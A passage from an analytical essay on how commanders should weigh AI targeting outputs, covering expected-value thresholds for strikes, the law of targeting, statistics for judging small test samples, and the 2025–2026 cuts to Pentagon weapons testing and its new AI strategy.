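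The value of 0.32 generously assumes that the check never rejects a real launcher and that it catches 80% of the mistakes still on the list. If it rejected one real launcher in five, the value would fall to 0.14. The last two false alarms are also likely to be hard to catch, because they have already got past both the detector and a drone. If the aircraft caught only 60% of such cases, the value would be −0.06 and the strikes would no longer be worthwhile. A second look through the same kind of camera, from the same angle, might catch hardly any.

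Breaking Defense reported that Brigadier General David Kumashiro, then with the Air Force staff, described a quicker check at an Association of the US Army conference on AI. A person looks at the output and asks, "does this make sense?" This takes seconds and should catch a flying school bus. It will catch fewer mistakes like taking the fire engine with a ladder on its roof for a launcher, because a launcher on that road would make sense too.

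### When there is no time to check

A truck may drive away while the staff is checking it. If half of the vehicles leave before the second aircraft arrives, the commander misses half of the launchers but also avoids half of the mistaken strikes, and the check is still worth 0.06 per vehicle. If two-thirds leave, the check has a slightly negative value, and ignoring the trucks is better. Striking them unchecked is still worth −1.0. Lack of time for a check is therefore a reason to let the truck go, unless the evidence is already strong enough for a strike.

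Urgency can justify a strike if it raises *B*. If the launcher is about to fire at a crowded barracks, destroying it might be worth 10, which lowers the threshold to 19/29, or 66%. An output with a 90% chance of being correct then passes. But a commander who cites urgency should be able to name the harm that waiting would cause, because killing a fire crew by mistake is no less harmful when their fire engine was driving away.

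Officers often learn a rule of thumb, associated with General Colin Powell, that a commander needs at least 40% of the information before deciding and will often be too late after gathering 70% (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024, *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*). These percentages describe how much of the available information has come in, and they would be very poor thresholds for *p* in targeting. A commander who struck whenever an identification was at least 70% likely to be right would be wrong in up to three strikes out of ten.

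Probasco and colleagues argue that the speed and number of decisions should match the quality of the tools and the risk. Commanders are under pressure to decide faster than that, because a tool that produces targets quickly creates a queue for the people who check them. Defense One (2026) argued that, before the strike on a girls' school, American forces in Iran were selecting targets faster than they could verify them.

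### Comparing the tool with a person

A detector's mistakes look less serious when it is compared with a human observer instead of a perfect one. Human commanders and their staffs caused the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2015 airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list among commanders' mistakes. Coffman said that human gunners scanning through a sight detect only 80% to 85% of targets, and he wanted automation to be at least as good.

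Suppose an analyst finds 85% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles. With time to check all 1,000 images, the analyst finds 17 launchers and raises about 20 false alarms. The value for directing drones is about 12, roughly double the detector's 5.75. If the analyst has time for only a quarter of the images, the value drops to about 3 and the detector is the better choice.

But only 46% of the analyst's alerts are correct, so they are not good enough for a strike either. Coffman's standard is too strict for the drone flights when analysts are short of time. It is too lax for the strike because a sensible commander would not bomb a truck on one analyst's first impression.

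The analyst and the software may do better together. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag about 15 launchers and one other vehicle, for a precision of 94%. But poor light or a good decoy can fool both, and an analyst who sees the software's yellow box first may be inclined to agree with it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), for example, tested how people respond to such advice, comparing the United States Military Academy with the general public. To get the full benefit of a second opinion, a staff would have to collect the analyst's answer before showing the box.

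### Where the arithmetic stops

Military lawyers have proposed a very similar formula for deciding when an attacker is certain enough about a target to strike it. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, compare the value of the desired effect, multiplied by its probability, with the value of unintended harm to civilians, multiplied by its probability. If every strike hits and every destroyed launcher has the desired effect, their comparison reduces to *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

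Their version also includes the chance that hitting the target will achieve what the commander wants. An enemy with spare launchers may fire from another one an hour later, and better image recognition would not prevent that. If destroying a launcher has the desired effect only half the time, *B* is effectively 0.5, and the threshold for the strike rises from 95% to 97.4%.

Schmitt and Schauss warn against using their formulas as mechanical calculations, and they set no numerical threshold, partly because there is no agreed scale for comparing civilian lives with military gains. In the 1970s, some delegates negotiating the rule against excessive civilian harm objected that it compared things with no common measure. Setting *C* at 19 means that destroying 19 launchers just makes up for one mistaken strike. Many officers would rightly refuse to say that aloud, but a headquarters that allows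 strikes at 95% confidence, where one in 20 may hit the wrong vehicle, has accepted a similar trade without discussing it.

An average can also hide the worst cases. Suppose one false alarm in 50 is a full bus, and striking it would do 500 units of harm, while striking any of the others would do 9. The average is about 19. A commander who used 19 everywhere would be too cautious about lone vehicles in the desert and far too willing to strike near a bus station.

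The law also forbids some attacks that the formula would justify. If the commander raised the value of destroying a launcher from 1 to 52, the formula would justify strikes on all 67 original alerts, although 49 of them were not launchers. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not joined, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt and to do everything feasible to verify a target. A commander may not attack a vehicle known to be a fire engine on its way to a fire, or attack on mere speculation, however valuable the launcher.

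Lawyers disagree about how much doubt the law allows when a commander attacks a target. Schmitt and Schauss hold that a more valuable target can justify more uncertainty, and they accept that an attack may be lawful despite a significant chance of misidentification. As they report, Adil Haque requires at least a reasonable belief, with evidence that clearly outweighs the evidence for civilian status. Haque would raise the standard steeply for less valuable targets, because killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop somebody dangerous. An alert with a 27% chance of being right could not meet Haque's minimum. Such a minimum seems wise, since the people who estimate *B* often want the strike.

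Schmitt and Schauss also discuss Geoffrey Corn's proposal to require less information about military equipment in a conventional battle than about objects that civilians normally use. Base rates give this some support, because a launcher-shaped vehicle in an armoured column is much more likely to be a launcher than one in a village, even if the pictures are equally good.

The law and the formula can also differ on whether to check again. If *p* is 99%, one more check prevents an expected loss of 0.152 but causes a loss of 0.2, so the formula favours skipping it. Under Schmitt and Schauss's reading of the law, an attacker who still has real doubts must use any feasible means of verification, and a check stops being feasible only when its military disadvantage is excessive compared with the civilian risk. A disadvantage of 0.2 would hardly be excessive against a risk of 0.152. Schmitt and Schauss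 would object to settling the matter with such figures, but their standard clearly favours checking more than a break-even rule does.

### How much do the guesses matter?

Nobody can measure *B* and *C* precisely, but many decisions don't require it. If 27% of alerts are correct, sending the drone is worthwhile as long as the loss from a wasted flight is less than about 37% of the value of a find. Striking on those alerts isn't worthwhile if the harm from a mistaken strike is more than about 37% of the value of destroying a launcher. Two officers could disagree widely about these values and still make the same choice if their estimates fall on the same side of that threshold.

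At 90%, the guess matters more, because the strike passes if *C* is below nine times *B* and fails if it is above. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of software for allocating donated kidneys, handles this kind of uncertainty by reporting results for seven cost ratios, from 0.1 to 9, fixed in advance. A military staff could do the same before an operation. If the answer changes within the plausible range, the staff should look for better evidence about the truck instead of arguing over whether *C* is eight or ten times *B*. The chance *p* is also an estimate, often from a few tests, so a narrow pass is even less reassuring.

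The formula works best for questions such as whether a vehicle is a launcher. An Army War College article notes that operators can, at least in principle, verify the answers to such questions. The formula is harder to apply to a course of action. If a "correct" plan means one that makes the enemy withdraw, the withdrawal is counted in both *p* and *B*. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe the same mistake in medicine, where doctors may count an outcome twice if it also defines the disease. A staff can avoid double counting by applying the threshold to separate claims within the plan, such as whether a bridge will carry a tank.

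### What commanders say they do

Commanders rarely describe their decisions in terms of thresholds. In 2019 General Robert Brown, who had recently retired from commanding the US Army in the Pacific, called the use of AI advice "an art and a science". If a commander is very confident in the data, Brown said, the analysis might make up 75% of the decision and judgement 25%. In other cases the proportions might be reversed.

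These percentages are weights, so they can't be compared directly with a threshold of 95%. A commander could base three-quarters of a decision on the software and still demand near certainty before a strike. Like the formula, Brown's advice gives a tool more influence when there are good grounds to believe its output. But it leaves out the consequences of being wrong, which raised the threshold from 20% to 95% in the launcher example although the data stayed the same.

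Much of an officer's judgement belongs inside the calculation, though Brown's division also makes the two sound like alternatives. An officer who knows that a missile brigade moved into the valley last night may reasonably expect 20% of the vehicles there to be launchers instead of 2%. At 20%, the detector's precision would be 82% instead of 27%. Knowing about the brigade may help more than having a better model, but if the report about it is false, the officer will trust the alerts far too much.

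Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US special operations, put more weight on the consequences in May 2026. In Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026), he said that whoever decides to use lethal force must have "trust and confidence" that it will stay within the law of armed conflict. This implies a high threshold for strikes, but he gave no figure. He also warned that no algorithm perfectly models a "black swan", a rare event that nobody expected. A value of *p* from past tests gives no protection against such an event, so commanders have reason to want some margin above the threshold when lives are at stake.

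Official standards are not numerical either. American rules of engagement in Iraq and Afghanistan required "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate, and a 2013 US policy on counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields required "near certainty", according to Schmitt and Schauss. Under the British manual, attackers should give a person the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial". These phrases leave room for context, but two officers can read the same one very differently. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army website, argues that Australia's targeting doctrine still did not state in 2026 what standard a soldier must meet when AI makes the recommendation. Without a rule that sets the threshold, one commander might accept an AI identification at 80% confidence while another insisted on 99%.

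## How much can a small number of tests tell a commander?

To compare a tool's chance of being right with the reliance threshold, a commander needs a measurement of that chance, which often comes from only a few dozen tests. Suppose an image recognition model labels 30 vehicles on a desert test range "launcher", and 28 of the labels (93%) are correct. The commander wants to know the model's reliability, which is the share of such labels that would be correct over years of tests in the same conditions with the same mix of vehicles. Luck strongly affects a score from 30 tests, so the reliability could be well below 93% or somewhat above it.

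### What 28 out of 30 shows

If the reliability is *r*, and each label is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance of exactly *k* correct labels in *n* tests is

[*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *r*ᵏ(1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

A model with a reliability of 78% would score 28 or more only about 2.5% of the time. A model with a reliability of just over 99% would score 28 or less just as rarely. Statisticians therefore give 78% to 99% as the 95% confidence interval. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a guide for US Army statisticians, tabulates the lower limits. The 95% means that if many teams ran such tests and calculated intervals this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true reliability.

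Many officers will have learned a simpler formula, the observed share *s* plus or minus 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). For 28 out of 30 it gives 84% to 102%. The upper limit is impossible, and the lower limit is too high. For 30 out of 30 it gives exactly 100%, with no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small AI tests in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and found that this formula usually makes the range too narrow. Even with 100 questions, its "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

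They recommend either a Bayesian interval or Wilson's method, whose formula is in *Confidence intervals*, a handbook page from NIST, the US standards institute. Wilson's method gives 79% to 98% here, so the choice between the two hardly matters to a commander. Reporting a range at all matters more. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of over 400 published AI benchmarks, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

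### Perfect scores

A tool with reliability *r* gets *n* out of *n* right with probability *r*ⁿ. To see how bad a tool could be and still plausibly get a perfect score, set

*r*ⁿ = 0.05.

A tool with 74% reliability would pass all ten of ten tests about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ten successes in ten tests therefore show, at 95% confidence, only that reliability exceeds about 74%. This limit is one-sided because a commander's main worry is that the tool is worse than it looks.

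Solving the same equation for *n* gives the number of tests needed, ln 0.05 / ln *r*. For 95% reliability this is 58.4, so testers need 59 tests without a failure. For 99% they need 299. A technical report from JPL, the American space laboratory, used the same formula for pass-or-fail tests. Dividing three by the acceptable error rate gives a quick approximation, in these cases 60 and 300.

| Tests, all successful | Reliability exceeds (95% confidence) |
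|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

One failure makes the number of tests needed much larger. Collins calculates that demonstrating 90% reliability takes 29 tests with no failures, or 46 with one. For 95% reliability, the number rises from 59 to 93.

Good tools can also easily fall short of the rule. A tool with 97% reliability would pass all 59 tests only 17% of the time, and one with 99% reliability would do so 55% of the time. A failure in test 40 is therefore weak evidence that the tool is unfit. The testers have not yet shown the reliability they hoped to show, and they may need to run more tests.

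### When the important cell is empty

A larger programme might run 60 tests in which the model gets 57 labels right. Its overall score is 95%, with an interval of 86% to 99%. The testers then split the results by terrain, weather and target type.

| Conditions | "Launcher" labels correct | "Tank" labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Desert, clear | 18 of 18 | 14 of 14 |
| Desert, dust | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
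| Woodland, clear | 3 of 3 | 8 of 9 |
| Woodland, snow | no tests | 3 of 4 |

A brigade that has to find launchers in snowy woodland has no test results for that task. The nearest results are three successes in three tests with launchers in clear woodland, which show only that reliability there exceeds 37%, and three in four with tanks in snow, which show that it exceeds 25%. More than half of the 60 tests took place in clear desert, so the 95% mostly reflects how well the model works there.

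Bowyer and colleagues advise analysing each sub-task separately, because results from different sub-tasks don't come from one uniform population. This can leave few tests per sub-task, which is a common problem in civilian testing too. They mention a mathematics benchmark with about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 tests, so it would leave every cell in the table blank except the first.

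To show 95% reliability in each of the eight cells, testers would need 472 tests in total without a failure, and eight cells is a very coarse division. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists sun angle, wind, vegetation, snow, passing civilians and enemy actions among the factors that can affect a system, and estimates that the combinations could easily run to billions or trillions. The guidebook covers systems that act physically, not human decision aids, but the same snow and sun angles can affect a detector that only advises an analyst.

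Testers don't have to try every combination of target and conditions. The Department of Defense recommends a method called design of experiments, in which testers choose combinations that give as much information as possible per test, then estimate the effect of each factor. If snow lowers accuracy by ten percentage points for tanks, they might assume that it does about the same for launchers. This is reasonable if snow blurs all outlines alike, but badly wrong if it hides the launch tubes in particular. If no one has tested launchers in snow, the data can't show which is the case.

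### Using desert tests for a fight in snow

The commander may have to decide before anyone can run tests in the snow. The 30 desert tests are still useful evidence, but it would be reckless to count them as snow tests. Bayesian statistics can give them partial weight. It starts with a prior, which describes how likely each possible level of reliability was before the tests, and then updates it with the results. The Department of Defense recommends such methods for combining earlier knowledge with new test data.

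The simplest prior is uniform, which means that every reliability from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start. After *a* correct and *b* wrong labels, the expected reliability is

(*a* + 1) / (*a* + *b* + 2).

With 28 correct and two wrong, the expected reliability is 29/32, or 91%. If the staff counts each desert test as one fifth of a snow test, the 28 successes become 5.6 and the two failures become 0.4. The expected reliability in snow is then 6.6/8, or about 83%. The plausible range is much wider than before, with a 95% chance that the reliability lies between 52% and 99%. There is only about a 15% chance that it exceeds 95%.

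The one fifth is a judgement, not a calculated value. It assumes that five desert tests are about as informative about performance in snow as one test in snow would be. An engineer who knows that the model depends on contrast with pale ground might choose one tenth, which gives an expected reliability of 76%. The figure rises to 88% with one half, which somebody might choose after seeing earlier versions do equally well in both places. The strike in the launcher example needed 95% and the drone flight only 20%, so an officer using any of the three fractions would make the same decision about each.

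The prior also matters when there is so little evidence. The uniform prior counts as two tests, one right and one wrong, while the desert evidence counts as only six. With another common prior, which counts as one test, the expected reliability would be 87%.

A more serious problem with the method is that discounting the desert results only moves the estimate towards the prior's average of 50%. It does not account for a belief that snow makes the model worse. Maven reportedly dropped from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, well below that average. A staff with good reason to expect such a drop should use a prior with a lower average.

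Even a test in the right terrain may overstate how well a tool will perform in combat. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* points out that most AI benchmarks use clean data and unambiguous tasks. An enemy, by contrast, constantly tries to conceal what it is doing.

A few tests in the snow would outweigh these guesses, and ten would count for more than the 30 tests in the desert. The estimate would fall from 83% to 70% if the model got six of ten snow labels right, and rise to 92% if it got all ten right.

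### Why the range matters as well as the average

A commander who wants the best average result can ignore the range when making a single decision. The value of acting on one label, *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, depends only on the expected value of *p*. An estimate of 83% therefore leads to the same choice whether it comes from thousands of tests or mostly from guesswork.

This changes when many decisions depend on the same unknown reliability. Suppose the commander is deciding whether to send patrols to stop vehicles the tool has labelled "launcher". Stopping a correctly labelled vehicle is worth 1. A wrong label puts soldiers and a civilian driver at risk for nothing, a loss of 4, so a patrol is worth sending only if the label is more than 80% likely to be correct. If that probability is 82.5%, each patrol is worth 0.125 on average, and a commander who looked only at the average would send them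 all.

The commander could instead run ten tests in the snow first, and send the patrols only if at least eight labels are correct. Under the discounted estimate, this raises the average value to about 0.27 per label, because poor test results often stop the patrols when the model is poor. The gain is about 14 with 100 labels to act on, but only 0.14 with a single label, which is probably too little to justify the tests. If the commander had known for certain that the reliability was 82.5%, the tests would have been worth nothing in either case. Much of the value of testing therefore comes from the wide range of possible reliabilities.

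The range of possible reliabilities can also change the average outcome when a plan depends on several labels. A commander might move a reserve force because the model has labelled three vehicles "launcher", in a case where the move is wasted only if all three labels are wrong. If the model is known to be right 82.5% of the time and its errors are unrelated, the chance of a wasted move is 0.5%. With the uncertain estimate it is 1.6%, because a model that is bad in snow is bad for all three vehicles. Over 100 labels, a known reliability of 82.5% would normally mean between 10 and 25 mistakes, while under the uncertain estimate anything from almost none to about 50 is plausible. A headquarters that has planned for 25 wasted patrols may be unable to cope with 50.

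Errors can be correlated for more specific reasons as well. One type of decoy may fool the model every time, and one badly set camera may spoil every picture from a flight. This also affects what the original tests were worth. If the 30 desert labels came from six drone flights, with five labels from each, the five probably shared the same light, angle and vehicles. Statisticians estimate the effective number of tests as

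*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of labels per flight and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same flight. If ρ is 0.5, the 30 labels are worth only ten independent tests. The interval is then closer to the one for nine out of ten, which runs from 55% to almost 100%.

With so few flights, nobody can estimate ρ very well. Bowyer and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which groups of questions all referred to the same passage of text. The usual correction for such groups failed to give accurate intervals when there was little data. A tester who is limited to 30 labels will generally learn more by spreading them over 30 flights than over six.

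### Updates and enemy changes

These calculations assume that the model and its targets stay the same. Retraining an image recognition model changes many of the internal numbers that determine its labels, so the new version may learn to recognise snow-covered launchers but start confusing fire engines with launchers in the desert. Its overall score could stay at 93% even if its mistakes now occur where they do more harm. After an update, the old results are evidence about a related model, and a staff might discount them as it would tests from another terrain.

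Testers who have kept the old images can recover much of the lost evidence by running them through the new version. Running 30 images takes seconds and will show whether the new version has lost any of the abilities they cover. A good score means very little if the developers trained the new version on those same images, so the testers need to withhold some of the images from the developers.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be tested after software changes to confirm that critical safety features have not got worse. It also requires monitoring for changes in the system or its environment that call for more tests. The directive doesn't cover decision support systems, so a unit that receives a new version of one may have to ask what testing it has had.

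People also put equipment to new uses. The US military built the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb to hit static targets such as buildings, and crews later worked out how to use it against moving vehicles. The bomb worked well in that role, but the tests against buildings could not have shown that it would. A manual on the reliability of defence systems from the British society SaRS advises that an existing system may need a new evaluation if people use it in a new way or environment, though its field record may sometimes be enough.

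Changes by the enemy are harder to allow for, because an enemy who learns what defeats the model will do more of it. The 30 tests were then run on kinds of launchers that are becoming rare, and a commander who discounts the results as if the change were equally likely to help or hurt the model will be too optimistic.

Noticing a large drop in performance takes far fewer tests than proving high reliability. The Air Force's experimental program that was right about 25% of the time would have got seven or more right in only about one of every 285 sets of ten tests. Ten checks after each update, or whenever the enemy seems to be doing something new, would therefore almost always catch a failure that large, but they would usually miss a fall from 95% to 90%.

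### What thin evidence can support

The drone flights need a reliability of 20%, and the evidence from the desert is more than enough to show that. Even the low end of the discounted estimate for snow, 52%, is well above it. Three successes in three tests would be enough at 95% confidence. If there are no relevant tests, the commander can send drones to the first few labelled vehicles as an experiment, because little is lost if a flight is wasted.

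Those flights also produce evidence that deserves full weight, because each one checks a label in the right terrain and weather, against the current enemy and with the current software. If the unit records the results, it may know after a few weeks whether the model is good enough for patrols. CSET recommends that units share performance figures with data scientists and testers, who could combine the records of several brigades. But the records can be wrong, because a drone crew that mistakes a wooden launcher for a real one will record the model's label as correct.

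The strike requires 95% reliability, and neither the desert tests nor the snow estimate supports that figure. How much more evidence is needed depends on the commander's standard. With a uniform prior, the expected reliability reaches 95% after 18 successes in a row, so a commander using only this average could start striking soon after that. But there would still be a 38% chance that the true reliability was below 95%. The zero-failure rule requires 59 successes in a row and makes no assumption about which reliabilities were likely before testing.

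For strikes, the stricter standard seems wiser. A run of mistaken attacks would be much worse than the effort of another 41 tests, and the figure of 18 depends heavily on a prior that nobody has checked. Until those tests are run, the commander needs strong evidence from other sources that the truck is a launcher, and the model's label should add little to the case for attacking it.

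## Why is there so little test evidence on military AI?

A commander who needs 59 successful tests in snowy woodland will rarely find that anyone has run them. Wars are rare, realistic trials are expensive, and armed forces save little of what their sensors record. The United States probably publishes more about its weapons testing than most countries, but since 2025 its government has cut the main office that oversees such tests and told the armed forces to adopt new AI models faster.

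### Rare wars and poor records

Makers of driverless cars collect evidence whenever their cars drive. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) notes that Waymo, an American robotaxi company, has over 500,000 hours of data from the places where its cars are meant to operate. An army cannot collect anything similar for a war that hasn't started. Video from an earlier war helps only in part, because the drones over Iraq and Afghanistan mostly filmed an enemy that had few missile launchers and could rarely jam a drone or shoot one down.

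Armed forces also waste much of the evidence they could have. Old video can serve as a test only if somebody has recorded the right answers, such as which shapes were launchers. In 2024 the manager of Project Linchpin, an Army programme for supplying AI tools, said the Army's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. The technology chief of a Navy AI task force said the Navy captures only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produce. People can label footage later, but by then they may be unable to find out what an object was, especially if a missile destroyed it.

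Civilian research supplies little of the missing evidence. CSIS searched an online archive of research papers and found that the number of studies testing language models rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2% of such studies concerned defence, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biosecurity. Success is also harder to score in military tasks than in programming, where code either fixes a fault or doesn't. CSIS recommends "uplift" studies, in which people do the same task with and without AI. Such a study of the Air Force's DASH tools would have shown whether they improved the crews' final choices.

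### Slow trials and fast models

Testing accounts for 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons, according to a RAND estimate that Steckler cites. It can also take years. The Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012 and first flew it about a year later, but did not clear it for operations until 2019. Software is cheaper to test because a computer can process thousands of stored images overnight, but a realistic trial of an image recognition model still needs aircraft, vehicles, the right weather and people who try hard to hide.

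Six years of trials would be impractical for a language model that its maker replaces within months. If a new version came out every 30 days, testers would have to complete about two tests a day, all without failure, to reach 59 before the next version. They could reuse some, but not all, of the evidence from earlier versions. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that such models make it obsolete to test a system once and then use it indefinitely.

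Many existing test results are secret, often for good reason. An enemy who knew that a model missed launchers under snow-covered nets would use such nets to hide its launchers. But secrecy also keeps results from outside researchers, who might find mistakes in the tests, and sometimes from units that use the tool but have a lower security clearance.

### The cut to the Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam. The office oversees the services' tests of major weapons and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, so it can criticise a weapon that a service wants to buy. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff (Hegseth, 2025, *Reorganization of the Office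 of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*). He said this would remove redundant work and save more than $300 million a year.

Reports of the size of the cut range from just over half to about three-quarters, because they count different people.

| People counted | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Filled civilian posts | 106 | 30 | 72% |
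| Civilian and military staff | 94 | 45 | 52% |

The first two starting figures come from Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The third, 82 civilians, comes from a defence official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). That lower number may leave out civilians paid by the Army, Navy and Air Force, whom Hegseth sent back to their services. All three rows exclude contractors, whose support Hegseth ended within a week, so the office lost more working capacity than the table shows.

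The office has since recovered a little. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), shows 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026. The number of weapon programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because of staff shortages and partly because some programmes had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or subjects they didn't know well, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) points out that this is a warning about risk, and that GAO did not confirm any case of it happening.

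Most of this work concerns ships, aircraft and missiles, so the cut affects decision support systems less directly. But one of the two directorates that the office closed dealt with emerging technologies. The Pentagon's faster "middle tier" purchasing route also lies outside the office's formal mandate, and in February 2026 the office was monitoring only 15 of about 110 projects bought that way. An AI tool bought through this route may therefore reach a headquarters before any independent tester has examined it.

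The public now has less access to the office's past findings. In August 2026, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) and the House wrote to Hegseth that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. They asked him to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. The 2026 defence act had already required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job, and the lawmakers argued that the Pentagon was not complying.

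### The 2026 strategy and the presidential memorandum

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2026), issued an AI strategy that made speed its main measure of success. Under the strategy, the department's AI office must arrange deliveries so that troops can have the latest models within 30 days of public release. This is a target for what suppliers and the department must be able to do, though it is often described as an order to field every model within a month. The department is to use suppliers' ability to meet the target as a main criterion when buying models, which gives companies a strong reason to deliver quickly but no similar reason to deliver test results.

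The strategy also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The list of blockers to eliminate includes "test and evaluation and certification", along with contracting and hiring. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth saying that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks". The board cannot waive the law on operational testing of major weapons, but it can waive many of the rules for smaller software projects because they are the Pentagon's own.

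Kane and Chaudhry criticize the strategy but agree that many of the barriers the Pentagon has removed should have gone long ago. They object that it has not built enough capacity to evaluate the AI it now lets in. On 1 May, the Pentagon raised the number of companies allowed to supply advanced models for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluators. In October, Oliverio (2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*) reported GAO's finding that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

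The strategy's seven leading projects were due to give first demonstrations by 9 July. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the department had missed this deadline and made no statement about the projects' status. At least one of them, GenAI.mil, which gives military staff access to commercial models, was already in wide use. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that it had more than 1.2 million users. Under the strategy, the two main measures for deciding which tools get more money are usage and "mission impact", and usage is much easier to count.

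The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, instructs the security agencies to adopt AI faster and requires "rigorous" testing of whatever they adopt. Kane and Chaudhry complain that it names no office responsible for this testing, directs no funding to it and demands new models within a month. They are wrong about the deadline, because the 30-day target comes from the January strategy. They are mostly right about the missing office, although the memorandum does make the defense secretary, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence responsible for producing standard test methods.

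Those methods were due by 3 October, and an update of Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, was due by 3 September. Even if the agencies met the October date, the White House must review the methods before publication, and some may stay classified. The memorandum also calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. A range could fill many of the gaps in a commander's table of test results, but only after it is built and the trials are complete.

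### What the supplier and the user each don't know

The company behind a model may not have tested it for the work a commander's staff gives it, though the commander might assume it has. This was apparently the case when American forces used Anthropic's model Claude, which was available inside Maven. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, an Anthropic official said the company had not validated that the model could reliably compile target lists. The company also could not see how the military was using Claude, and its staff learned only afterwards that it had been used to plan the January 2026 raid into Venezuela.

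The official was anonymous, and Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon about limits on Claude's use, so the company had an interest in stressing the danger. The account shows that the people who built Claude didn't know whether it was good at compiling target lists, not that it was bad at it.

Anthropic does not know how often Claude is right when a targeting staff uses it, and the military does not necessarily know either. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and how well the model does on general tasks. But it does not have the secret reports that the staff puts into the model, and it never learns whether a building on the resulting list was really a command post. The staff has those reports, and sometimes an assessment of the building after the strike. But it cannot work out how often the model was right unless somebody also recorded what the model proposed and what the analysts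 changed.

The company and the headquarters can then each reasonably believe that the other has done the testing. The company expects an army to try out software before using it to choose targets, and the headquarters expects an approved product to have passed some relevant test. A former senior military official told Defense One that using these models was "almost becoming a journey of discovery for the government", and guessed that the companies had at most one or two people on site to help users.

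Two of the new rules affect this gap in opposite ways. The January strategy requires contracts to permit "any lawful use", so a supplier can no longer use the contract to limit its model to tasks it has tested. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that, without the government's knowledge and approval, no company can materially change a model that troops depend on. If officials asked for new test results before each approval, they would at least know when the old results had stopped applying.

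### Test first or field first?

Steckler quotes two former directors of the testing office, who warned that the cuts may leave troops with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". Limited early testing already left the Switchblade, an American exploding drone that costs roughly $100,000, unprepared for the jamming in Ukraine. Rushing may not even save time, because Kane and Chaudhry expect troops to bypass a model if nobody can tell them where it fails.

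Hegseth has openly accepted some of this danger. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. In other words, the Pentagon should buy more equipment that may not perform well, so that troops are less likely to lack something they need. This is a serious argument, and Steckler accepts that a country fighting for its survival may lose as much by waiting as by hurrying. Delaying a tool to test it leads to avoidable deaths only if the tool works, and the trial is meant to show whether it does. For example, a six-month trial of an image recognition model would lead to such deaths if a launcher hit a barracks during those months and the model would have found the launcher first.

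Supporters of speed reply that war is the best test. Stanley told the subcommittee that Maven and a related data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran, and that the question was no longer "whether it works". The figure is good evidence that the software can handle a huge amount of targeting work under real conditions, but it would include any strikes on the wrong buildings, so it is poor evidence that the targets were the right ones.

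*Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (Plummer, 2025) makes a better case for field use. Plummer, a former Army officer and defence official, recalls radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field. He proposes that no AI system go into production until its users have assessed whether it works with a poor connection, reduces their mental load, fits in with their other systems and fails gracefully. Users are very well placed to answer these questions, often better than engineers.

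However, none of the four questions is directly about how often the output is correct, and users may be unable to tell. An analyst notices at once when a program freezes, but may never find out about a launcher the program failed to mark. Plummer would weigh the users' verdict alongside formal tests, which seems right, because relying on that verdict alone would favour tools that are pleasant to use but make errors nobody notices.

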